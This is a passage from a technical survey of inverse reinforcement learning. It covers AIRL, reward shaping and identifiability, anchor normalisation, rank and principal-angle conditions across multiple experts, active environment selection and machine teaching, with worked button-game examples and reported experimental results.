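is the soft-optimal formula again, with $h$ in the place of $V$. Fu and colleagues prove that, if the true reward depends only on the state, $\hat R$ equals the true reward plus a constant and $h$ equals the optimal value function plus a constant.

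The proof also requires the dynamics to be *decomposable*. If two state-only rewards both explain the expert's behaviour, they differ by a shaping term, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$. This term cannot depend on the action, since neither reward does, so all the states that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step must have the same potential $\Phi$. Two states are linked if some state leads to both of them in one step, and the dynamics are decomposable if chains of these links connect all the states. The potential is then the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

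The two-button game fails this condition. X and Y are linked to each other, but neither is linked to the start or the end of the game. A state-only reward of 5 at the start, −4 in X and −5 in Y therefore also explains the expert, because it gives the same totals of 1 and 0. This reward still works if the wires are swapped. But if someone adds a third button that ends the game at once, pressing it earns a total of 5 under this reward, so the learner presses it and misses the true reward of 1 in X. Letting the agent wait in any state would add the missing links.

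Cao and colleagues found this condition too loose because it doesn't make the role of actions clear. When outcomes are random, the argument only shows that the *average* potential of the next state is the same for every action, which doesn't mean the potentials themselves are equal. For example, if an agent has only one action, which moves it at random to any state, all the states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. Their corrected condition is that only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action. Decomposability is enough if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state offers at least as many sufficiently different actions as it has possible next states.

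Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that only a state-only reward can carry over to all dynamics. This is too strong for rewards that may depend on the next state. Ng and colleagues' theorem shows that the bonus for entering X, subtracted on leaving, carries over to any dynamics even though it does not depend on the current state alone.

### The maze and the ant

The first test used random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and the policy it produced under new random dynamics was optimal. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and the resulting policy did little better than random behaviour under the new dynamics.

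Two harder tests used simulated physics. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall was on the left in training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these scores, averaged over five runs:

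| What the learner carried over | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Imitated policy, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward closed 98% of the gap between reusing the old policy and training on the true reward, but it closed only about half of the gap for the ant. The ant still learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. The action-dependent reward performed about as poorly as the old policy in both tasks. In the maze, it rewarded the agent for following the old route, which the wall now blocked.

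These 2017 results come from small simulations, but the comparison within AIRL is clean. AIRL failed when its reward took the action as an input, and removing that input was enough to make it succeed.

### When actions have real costs

The remedy assumes that the expert does not care about actions in themselves. People often do, since actions take effort, fuel or money.

Suppose button $a$ is stiff, and pressing it gives a reward of −2. With the original wiring, pressing $a$ also earns 1 in X, for a total of −1, while pressing $b$ earns 0. A soft-optimal expert presses $a$ about 27% of the time. A state-only reward can reproduce this figure exactly by making X worth 1 less than Y. After the swap, the learner therefore presses the stiff button to reach Y. Its true reward is −2, whereas copying the expert's more frequent choice, $b$, would have been optimal and earned 1. The regret is 3, compared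 with 1 for the shaped reward earlier.

Unlimited data would not expose this mistake in the two-button game, but more actions might. If a third button, $c$, also leads to X and is easy to press, the expert presses it about seven times as often as $a$. No state-only reward can explain that, since both buttons lead to the same room. Cao and colleagues turn this into a general test. A state-only reward fits the expert if and only if some function $v$ satisfies

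$$\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a_0]\big)$$

for every state and action, where $a_0$ is any fixed action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $n(k-1)$ equations for $n$ unknowns, so an environment with many actions gives the assumption many chances to fail. Passing the test is weaker evidence, as the stiff button shows.

If the equations have no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using the $v$ that comes closest to solving them in the least-squares sense, which makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also picks a reward by least squares and bounds the error in estimating it from finite data. Such a rule defines which reward the learner is estimating, but that reward need not be the true one. In the three-button game,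 least squares makes X and Y equally good and attributes the whole preference to the buttons.

A better fix, if the designer knows the action penalties, is for the learner to subtract them first and fit a state-only reward to what remains. If the learner knows that the penalty for pressing $a$ is 2, it correctly infers from the 27% that X is worth 1 more than Y.

Fu and colleagues' imitation tests, in which the environment did not change, suggest that restricting the reward to states can lower performance. On the simulated running task half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1839.8 when the reward could depend on actions, slightly above the expert's 1811.2, but 891.9 with a state-only reward. The loss was much smaller on the other three tasks. The drop may have occurred because a state-only reward cannot directly penalise actions, but the two scores cannot rule out other causes, such as a reward that is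 harder to learn from.

### Fixing the shaping by assumption

The soft-optimal formula leaves one unknown number per state. Demonstrations under other dynamics can supply the missing information; without them, the learner can fill it in with an assumption. *Anchor normalisation* assumes that it already knows the average reward of some reference behaviour in every state. In the notation of Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner picks an anchor policy $\mu$ and a function $g$, and requires

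$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)=g(s)\qquad\text{for every state }s.$$

In the simplest version, $\mu$ always takes one action $a_0$, such as giving a patient no treatment, and $g$ is zero. Economists use the same device when they set the payoff of an "outside option", such as buying nothing, to zero. Putting $R(s,a_0)=0$ into the soft-optimal formula gives

$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_0\big].$$

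This gives one equation per state, and when $\gamma<1$ the equations have exactly one solution. The less often the expert takes the anchor action in a state, the more it must gain there by doing something else. Once the learner has $V$, the formula gives the reward of every other action. Unlike AIRL's restriction, the anchor allows the reward to penalise particular actions.

The drawback is that the learner needs to know the anchor's reward. In the original two-button game, without the stiff button, the anchors could be pressing $b$ at the start and leaving in each room, all with an assumed reward of 0. This assumption is false because leaving X actually gives a reward of 1. The learner therefore concludes that X and Y are equally good and that pressing $a$ must itself be worth 1, which is the same shaped reward that failed when the wires changed.

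The general case follows from the same formulas. Let $\delta(s)$ be the assumed anchor reward minus the true one. The learner's value function is then wrong by

$$e(s)=\delta(s)+\gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\big[e(s')\mid s,a_0\big],$$

where $P_1$ and $\gamma_1$ are the dynamics and discount factor of the source environment, where the expert acted. In words, $e(s)$ is the discounted sum of the anchor errors that an agent would meet by always taking the anchor action. The learned reward differs from the true one by $e(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[e(s')]$, which is only shaping in the source environment. In a target environment with dynamics $P_2$ and discount factor $\gamma_2$, the learner acts as if each action carried an extra reward of

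$$\gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_2}\big[e(s')\mid s,a\big]-\gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\big[e(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

If nothing changes between the environments, this is zero. If the anchor's true reward differs from the assumed one by the same amount in every state, $e$ is constant and the error changes no decision in a task that never ends. The error can change decisions when $e$ varies from state to state.

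Medicine offers a plausible example. An hour of severe illness is bad whether or not a doctor treats it. If the true reward includes that, setting the reward of no treatment to zero in every state will build the benefit of preventing severe illness into the reward for giving a drug. The learner may then go on prescribing the drug in a population where it no longer works.

### Estimating the source and target together

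Hao and colleagues take the anchor as given and study the problem of finite data. The learner has expert demonstrations from the source environment and recordings from the target environment, which can be made by anyone and don't include rewards. The obvious *modular* approach estimates the reward from the source data, freezes it, and then uses it to compute values in the target, so any error in the estimated reward carries over into the values.

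Their *coupled* estimator solves both stages together by fitting a pair of functions, one for the source reward and one for the target values, to the source and target equations. A second set of functions tests for violations of these equations, and the estimator selects the pair that does best on the tests. In the modular approach, a small *source residual*, the amount by which the fitted source function misses its equation, shifts the target values in proportion to its size. Solving the equations jointly adds a correction to the target equation that cancels this shift to first order.

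With unlimited data the two approaches give the same answer, so coupling does not correct a false anchor. It also does not remove errors in the estimated dynamics. Hao and colleagues caution that the coupled estimator solves a larger problem and is not guaranteed to perform better on every dataset.

They compared the approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments, using no treatment as the anchor. The target environment differed from the source in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The source data contained 2,500 episodes of 20 steps each, and the target data contained 25,000. At the lowest target temperature, 0.05, coupling reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.38 to 6.739, with all states weighted equally. The error of the action values, weighted by how often they occurred in the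 data, fell from 5.413 to 3.173, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

Cutting value error by 92% cut regret by less than 2%. Decisions depend on differences in value between actions in the same state, so an error that shifts all the values by the same amount doesn't change the decision. Hao and colleagues' breakdown fits this explanation, since nearly all of the modular approach's value error came from misestimating the value of the chosen actions rather than from choosing different ones. Coupling would therefore matter more to a hospital predicting how patients will fare than to one only choosing treatments.

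A variant that started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction had a reward error of 18.62, compared with 4.756 for the full coupled estimator and 5.632 for the modular one. Its regret was also 0.168.

### Shaping on purpose

Shaping complicates reward inference, but it can be useful afterwards, when an agent trains on the inferred reward in a new environment. The designer then chooses $\Phi$ and computes $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ from the states that the agent actually reaches. The theorem applies, so a badly chosen potential can slow learning but can't change the optimal policies.

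Klassen explains that a good choice for the potential $\Phi$ is the optimal value function. The shaped value of every state is then zero, and the agent no longer has to plan ahead, because the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. Nobody knows the optimal values before training, but a rough estimate may be enough. For a grid where each step gives a reward of $-1$ and moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

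This ideal training reward is similar to the cloning reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Both score an action by how far it falls short of the best the agent can do from that state. The ideal training reward is very easy to learn from in the environment it was computed for, but it transfers worse than most rewards when it is reused in another environment as a table of action scores.

The designer can also get this benefit without changing the reward by starting the agent's Q-values at $\Phi$ instead of adding the bonus. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that several common algorithms make the same updates throughout learning either way.

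AIRL's discarded term $h$ could serve as such a potential, because it approximates the optimal values in the training environment. In the shifted maze, it would at first steer the agent towards the side that the wall now blocks. The route on the right would still be best under the shaped reward, and an agent that kept exploring would find it.

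## Demonstrations from several environments

In the two-button game, pressing $a$ and entering room X always went together. Swapping the wires separates them. If the same expert plays again after the swap, the learner can compare the two sets of recordings.

With the original wiring, a soft-optimal expert with temperature 1 presses $a$ 73% of the time under both the true reward, which gives 1 for leaving X, and the shaped reward, which gives 1 for pressing $a$. After the swap, the expert would press $b$ 73% of the time under the true reward, but would still press $a$ 73% of the time under the shaped reward. Twenty or thirty presses after the swap would usually be enough to rule out the shaped reward.

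A second wiring also resolves the case of the stiff button, which a state-only reward got wrong. Let $c$ be the reward for pressing $a$ minus the reward for pressing $b$, and let $x$ be the reward for leaving X minus the reward for leaving Y. The log-odds of the expert pressing $a$ over $b$ are $c+x$ with the original wiring and $c-x$ after the swap. An expert who loses 2 by pressing $a$ and gains 1 by leaving X presses $a$ 27% of the time before the swap and about 5% after it, so $c+x=-1$ and $c-x=-3$. The only solution is $c=-2$ and $x=1$. The learner therefore recovers both the penalty for pressing the button and the value of the room, without assuming that actions carry no reward of their own.

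### The overlap of two shaping spaces

The same reasoning works in general. A soft-optimal expert acting under dynamics $P_1$ reveals the reward up to potential shaping. The possible shaping terms form a space $\mathcal U_1$, with one free number for each of the $n$ states. An expert with the same reward acting under dynamics $P_2$ leaves a different space, $\mathcal U_2$, because shaping depends on where each action leads. If the learned reward $\hat R$ fits both experts, its difference from the true reward $R^*$ must be a shaping term under both sets of dynamics:

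$$\hat R-R^*\ \in\ \mathcal U_1\cap\mathcal U_2.$$

This overlap always contains the constant rewards, because a potential of $c$ in every state adds $(\gamma-1)c$ to every reward, regardless of which states the actions lead to. At best, the overlap contains nothing else, which is enough for the learner because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any decision in a task that never ends.

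### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues gave a condition under which two experts identify the reward up to a constant, but it refers to all possible pairs of value functions, which makes it hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation on one matrix. Both experts have the same reward, so the soft-optimal formula must give the same answer for each:

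$$\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb E_{P_1}[v_1(s')\mid s,a]=\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb E_{P_2}[v_2(s')\mid s,a].$$

The learner knows the policies and the dynamics, so the unknowns are the two value functions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with $n$ entries each. With $k$ actions there are $nk$ linear equations. Write $P_{i,a}$ for the transition matrix of action $a$ in environment $i$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

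$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P_{1,a_1} & I-\gamma_2P_{2,a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P_{1,a_k} & I-\gamma_2P_{2,a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

The rank falls one short of the number of unknowns because of the constant that no expert can reveal.

Random environments seem to meet the condition easily. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions under 100 seeds, and the rank was the required 35 every time. In a grid of 100 cells, increasing how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring cell from 20% to 40% of moves was enough to meet the condition.

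Two experts in the same grid with different discount factors also met the condition. A patient expert gives more weight to later rewards than an impatient one, so shaping that doesn't affect one expert's behaviour usually affects the other's. Comparing the two experts works under exactly the condition that would let a learner identify a state-only reward from one expert. This might be useful to economists, who can seldom change the laws of an economy but may observe firms or people who differ in patience.

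Some environments do not meet the condition, however many experts the learner observes. Suppose part of the state is the weather, which the agent cannot influence. A driver who likes sunshine and a driver who doesn't care about it will drive the same way, so the learner cannot infer from any recording how much a driver values sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that any such *exogenous* variable makes the reward unidentifiable, even if it behaves differently in different environments.

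The value of sunshine won't matter to a learner that cannot change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask a weaker question: when will every reward that fits the first two experts produce an optimal policy in a given third environment? The answer is another comparison of ranks, which is equivalent to

$$\mathcal U_1\cap\mathcal U_2\subseteq\mathcal U_3.$$

If the reward functions that still fit the demonstrations from the first two environments differ only by shaping in the third, watching an expert in the third would add no information about the reward.

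They tested this in a windy grid with 400 states, where each state combined a position with a wind direction and the wind pushed the agent one extra cell. The reward was never identifiable, but after four experts had acted under different distributions of wind, a fifth added no information. The learned reward then gave optimal policies under other wind distributions. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the exogenous variable was a shock to productivity. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification, but observing two firms facing shocks with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 was still enough to predict the behaviour of a firm facing a volatility of 0.6.

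Knowing the reward's structure also helped in the investment model. Once the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, it identified the weights exactly from the same two firms.

### When the rank condition barely holds

These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, it can only find a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can be the exact opposite of the true one.

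Their counterexample has two rooms, 0 and 1, and two buttons, also numbered 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 for each step in room 1 and 0 for each step in room 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. In the first environment, the expert moves to room 0 with probability 0.75 whichever button it presses. In the second environment, that probability is 0.25, except that pressing button 0 in room 0 raises it slightly, to $0.25+\beta$. The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero.

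Suppose the learner infers the *negated* reward, $-1$ for each step in room 1. In the first environment, the expert presses buttons at random, and so would an agent with the negated reward, so the negated reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. In the second environment, the expert slightly prefers button 1 in room 0. With $\beta=0.01$, it presses that button 50.2% of the time, while an agent with the negated reward would press it 49.8% of the time. The learner would need around 200,000 presses in room 0 before the expert's preference was two standard errors from chance.

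In a third environment, the buttons matter a great deal. In room 0, button 0 keeps the agent there and button 1 sends it to room 1, where it stays for good. A learner with the negated reward presses button 0 about 96% of the time to stay out of the rewarding room. If it starts in room 0, its value under the true reward is 5.9, compared with 15.5 for the best policy. If it starts in room 1 it loses nothing, because it cannot leave. With both starts equally likely, the regret is 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (The dynamics printed in their paper differ slightly and give a regret of 1.14, so the printed formula is probably a misprint.)

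The second expert provided the missing information, but so little that any realistic amount of noise would hide it. A yes-or-no condition cannot detect this problem.

### From rank to angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with the angles between the shaping spaces. Pick one direction from each space so that the two are as close together as possible. The angle between them is the first *principal angle*. Then pick another pair in the same way, each perpendicular to the directions already picked from its own space, and continue. Formally,

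$$\cos\theta_i=\max_{v\in\mathcal U_1,\ w\in\mathcal U_2}\langle v,w\rangle\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert v\rVert=\lVert w\rVert=1,\quad v\perp v_j,\ w\perp w_j\ \text{ for } j<i,$$

where $v_j$ and $w_j$ are the earlier picks. The first angle is always zero, because both spaces contain the constants. The second, $\theta_2$, is greater than zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the counterexample it shrinks in proportion to $\beta$.

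A small angle between the two shaping spaces magnifies the error caused by finite data. The spaces can be pictured as two lines on a page that cross at the true reward at an angle $\theta_2$. Perfect data from each expert would confine the learned reward to one line, so the two experts together would identify the crossing. Finite data confines it only to a band extending a distance $\bar\varepsilon$ on either side of each line. The two bands overlap in a diamond whose far corners are $\bar\varepsilon/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ from the centre. The learned reward can therefore be wrong by up to twice $\bar\varepsilon$ if the lines cross at 60 degrees, and by up to about 57 times $\bar\varepsilon$ if they cross at 2 degrees.

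This gives a guarantee for transfer to *any* dynamics $P$. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then

$$\text{Regret}(\hat R,P)\ \le\ \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are positive constants that depend on the entropy bonus, the size of the task and the range of rewards. The proof also needs every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency.

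The bound is useful for comparing pairs of environments but of little use for certifying a reward. For the usual entropy bonus, it contains the factor $\exp\big(2r_{\max}/((1-\gamma)\tau)\big)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\tau$ is the temperature. If $r_{\max}$ and $\tau$ are both 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that their conditions are for the worst case. Using Tsallis entropy as the bonus avoids the exponential growth, but the theorem then applies to experts who make a different pattern of mistakes.

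Their second theorem covers a learner with only one expert, who acts under dynamics $P_0$:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat R,P)\ \le\ \frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\ D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P_0,P)\Big\}.$$

Here $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner considers, and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the shaping spaces of the old and new dynamics. More demonstrations reduce the first term, but the second depends only on how much the environment has changed. A reward learned on one track should therefore work on a slightly wetter track.

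If the transition probabilities change little, the angles between the shaping spaces must be small, but small angles don't imply similar transition probabilities. For example, one environment might send the agent to room 0 with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25, regardless of which button it presses. The two have identical shaping spaces, so a reward learned in one transfers perfectly to the other, but seeing an expert in both is no better than seeing one. A designer choosing a second environment should therefore look for one where the *actions* have different consequences, rather than one that merely looks different.

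An experiment with a windy grid supports the link between angle and transfer. Two experts acted under equally strong winds, one blowing north and the other east. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour varied the wind's strength, meaning the chance that it pushed the agent, from 1% to 100%, and gave the learner between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. They then tested the learned reward under a south wind, and in still air with the effects of the actions rotated. Stronger winds widened the angle between the experts' environments, and the learned reward transferred better in both tests.

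### If the learner can build any environment

The theorems above take the environments as given. A learner that can choose them may need far fewer demonstrations. Amin and Singh worked out the extreme case, in which the learner can make any action lead to any state. They assume that the agent is exactly optimal and that the reward depends only on the state.

Their method first finds the best state. It pairs the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, between staying in one state and moving to the other. The agent's choice eliminates one state from each pair, so every experiment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.

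For each remaining state, the method then offers the agent a gamble. The agent can stay put, or it can take an action that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability $p$ and to the best state otherwise. Suppose the three rooms contain the pit, so that L is worth −10, M is worth 0 and R is worth 1. An agent in M is indifferent when

$$p\times(-10)+(1-p)\times1=0,$$

which gives $p=1/11$. The value of M is therefore 10/11 of the way from the worst room to the best. The learner finds this $p$ by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie, and it can do so for all states at once. For 100 states and an error of at most 0.001, the whole method takes about 24 experiments.

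Amin and Singh regard such complete control as unrealistic. An experimenter can usually build walls in a maze but cannot make one corner lead directly to another. In the earlier maze, where a second cell $y$ might hold a smaller prize than $x$, walls are enough to measure the reward at $y$. In their example, the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.8, $y$ would then be worth at least 21% as much as $x$, because the agent gives up $x$ to save at least seven steps.

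Amin and Singh propose a greedy strategy for choosing from a limited list of environments. For each environment, the learner calculates how much of the feasible set it would rule out if the agent behaved in the least informative way possible, then tries the environment where this amount is largest. They prove that this strategy rules out nearly as much as the best possible strategy with $n$ experiments, provided that it can use a logarithmic factor more experiments.

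In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) went on to consider tasks that the learner does not choose. According to Villin and colleagues' summary, a learner that chooses the tasks can identify the reward if it sees the expert's policy in each, and even if an adversary chooses the tasks, the number of mistakes the learner makes is bounded. The bound holds because an adversary can cause a mistake only where the remaining candidate rewards disagree, and the expert's correction then rules some of them out. A bounded number of mistakes may still be unacceptable if one of them is walking into the pit.

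### Choosing from a fixed set

More recent work returns to soft-optimal experts and to realistic choices of environment. A robotics laboratory can easily change the friction or mass of an object, but each demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) have the learner search for environments where its current reward is likely to perform worst. They report that this gave more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random environments did, but the method has no guarantee. Choosing each environment also takes a lot of computation, because the number of planning problems to solve grows with both the number of environments and the number of rounds so far.

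Villin and colleagues' own method chooses environments by how much each would reveal. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $w$. For each available set of dynamics $P$, the method computes a matrix $H_P$, the second derivative of the optimal soft value with respect to the weights. For any direction $v$ in which the weights might change, $v^\top H_Pv$ measures how strongly the expert's behaviour under $P$ would respond. It is zero for shaping and for rewards in states the expert cannot reach. Adding up these matrices over the environments used so far gives the accumulated information, $H_k$. The *information gain* of $P$ is then

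$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^\top H_P\,v}{v^\top H_k\,v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions that at least one available environment can reveal.

Suppose the learner has 50 units of information about the penalty for a button and 2 units about the value of a room. One environment would add 5 units about the button, and another would add 1 unit about the room. The relative gains are 0.1 and 0.5, so the learner selects the second environment for a demonstration, even though it provides less information in total.

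The information gain also bounds the regret. After round $k$, the regret under $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for all available environments. The environment with the largest bound on regret is therefore also the one from which the learner can gain the most information.

$H_P$ depends on the true weights, so the learner has to use its current estimate of them, which may be poor at the beginning. The method starts with a *warm-up*, in which the learner sees the expert in each environment in turn before it begins to choose. The warm-up needed for the guarantee depends on the unknown reward, so nobody can calculate it in practice. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for it.

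Suppose there are $N$ demonstrations in total and the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds. With high probability, the regret under any dynamics $P$, including dynamics outside the available set, is then

$$\text{Regret}(\hat R,P)=\tilde{\mathcal O}\Big(\frac{d_*\,d_U}{N}\Big)+\mathcal O\big(g_\perp(P)\,B^2\big).$$

In the first term, $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the available environments can reveal, $d_*$ is a related measure that allows for noise, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. This term falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In the second term, $B$ is the largest length the weights can have, and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much behaviour under $P$ depends on directions that none of the available environments reveal. This term is a bias that more demonstrations cannot reduce. For example, if every available version of the button game connects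 $a$ to X and $b$ to Y, more demonstrations will not prepare the learner for a version with the wires swapped.

After the warm-up, the first term doesn't depend on the number of environments. If 99 of 100 environments are near-copies of one another, a learner that takes them in rotation gets 99% of its demonstrations from the copies.

### Tests on unseen dynamics

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner could choose among 10 sets of dynamics and saw 100 demonstrations in total. The 10 sets were either *uniform*, all differing from one another to a similar degree, or *mixed*, with some alike and others unlike the rest. The table gives the worst regret over 1,000 new sets of dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

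| Method | Uniform sets | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

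The last two rows weaken the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning. Under new dynamics, a reward learned from a single environment did worse than copying the expert. Learning a reward had an advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments, and in the mixed sets even rotation barely beat copying.

When the environments were about equally informative, the learner's method of choosing among them made little difference. In the mixed sets, choosing environments actively without a warm-up cut the worst regret by 36% compared with rotating through them. The active learner concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to the others and on the most isolated one, which could provide information the others could not.

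A second test used 100 small mazes, each with 49 states and randomly placed walls. The agent received a reward for reaching and waiting in one of three goal cells. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same worst regret that rotation reached with 100. With a warm-up, it needed about 60, which suggests that the warm-up was longer than necessary. Unlike the table above, this comparison covers only the mazes available for training.

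The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary cells it can reach are all worth the same. When the expert can reach a goal, its preference for that goal can hide small differences in value between the cells along the way. Locking the door to R in the three rooms would have worked for a similar reason.

All these tests were small enough for exact computation. The method has to solve a planning problem for each environment it uses, and its guarantees cover only finite tasks with linear rewards and known features. Villin and colleagues suggest learning the features with a neural network and applying the method to its last layer, but leave this to future work.

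### Choosing the feedback as well

People can also correct a robot or compare two of its attempts. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how a teacher who knows the true reward should choose both the environments and the type of feedback. This is *machine teaching*, which aims to find the smallest set of lessons that conveys a known target.

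They consider demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories, corrections and emergency stops. If the teacher makes no mistakes, each type says that one trajectory is at least as good as another. With a linear reward, every such statement becomes an inequality

$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\big)\ge0,$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ adds up the discounted features along trajectory $\xi$, and $\xi^+$ is the preferred trajectory. An emergency stop, for instance, means that halting was better than carrying on.

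The best type of feedback depends on how much of it the teacher can give. In a small example with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the feasible set most, because one demonstration implies that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as every alternative from the same start. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, because they can rank any two trajectories, even if both are bad or they start from different points.

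But even unlimited feedback from one environment may not identify a reward that works in another. Larian and colleagues prove that if trajectories in a second environment can differ in their features in ways that no pair of trajectories in the first can, then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first and fails in the second. On the closed test track, for example, comparisons and emergency stops reveal no more about the weight for striking a pedestrian than driven laps do.

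Their algorithm first lists every inequality that the training environments could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Then it selects individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same greedy way.

They tested it on 50 small grids and 50 versions of a grid with lava, holding out 10 of each. The learner's regret was zero on the held-out small grids for every type of feedback, and close to zero on the held-out lava grids. Random feedback under the same budget left higher regret in every case. In the lava grids, random emergency stops worked better than random comparisons. The stops tended to happen just before the robot entered the lava, whereas the two trajectories in a random comparison seldom differed in whether they touched it.

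With demonstrations alone, the teaching algorithm used only 4.3 grids on average, compared with 5.2 for random sampling. The difference is small, so most of the improvement must have come from which environments and lessons the algorithm chose. These results suggest how little feedback could be enough under ideal conditions. A real learner couldn't choose this well, because the algorithm needs to know the true reward to predict each piece of feedback. The held-out grids also came from the same generator as the training grids, so the test didn't include a new kind of environment.

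### If the experts want different things

Every method in this section assumes that the demonstrations share one reward. This is reasonable if one person drives on several tracks, but less so if each track has a different driver. Villin and colleagues show that their bounds still hold when the expert is suboptimal, with an added error proportional to the suboptimality, so small departures from optimal behaviour do limited damage. Differences in preferences between demonstrators can do more harm, because the learner may attribute them to the environment.

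Suppose two people play the button game. The first finds button $a$ stiff and plays with the original wiring. The second doesn't mind pressing $a$ and plays after the swap. Both gain 1 by leaving X. Both press $a$ 27% of the time, the first because the effort of pressing it outweighs the reward from the room, and the second because $b$ now leads to X. If the learner treats them as one person, it has to solve $c+x=-1$ and $c-x=-1$. The solution gives pressing $a$ a reward of $-1$ and makes the two rooms equally good, which is false for both players.

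The equations have an exact solution, so the learner gets no sign of its mistake. Such mistakes are easier to detect in larger tasks. With 18 states and 5 actions, two experts provide 90 equations for 36 unknowns, and recordings from people with different rewards would usually contradict each other. Some methods use this disagreement by penalising rewards that explain one demonstrator but not the others.

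## Choosing the features of the reward

The method that Villin and colleagues use to choose environments assumes that the learner already knows which features the reward depends on. Someone has to supply that list, and the list decides how the reward extends to new states. If the learner computes the reward from features, $R(s)=g(\phi(s))$, then

$$\phi(s)=\phi(s')\ \Longrightarrow\ R(s)=R(s').$$

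A learner whose only feature is whether a road is paved gives all paved roads the same reward, including those in a city it has never seen. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that a reward learned on features can transfer between scenarios that share those features.

### Paved and lit roads

Suppose a driver travels at night and always has to choose between a road that is paved and lit and one that is neither. The driver is soft-optimal with temperature 1 and takes the paved, lit road 73% of the time. If $w_p$ is the weight for paving and $w_l$ the weight for lighting, the log-odds of that choice are $w_p+w_l$, so the weights add up to about 1. More recordings of these choices would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but would not show how it divides between the two features.

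| Weights (paving, lighting) | Paved, lit | Dirt, dark | Paved, dark | Dirt, lit |
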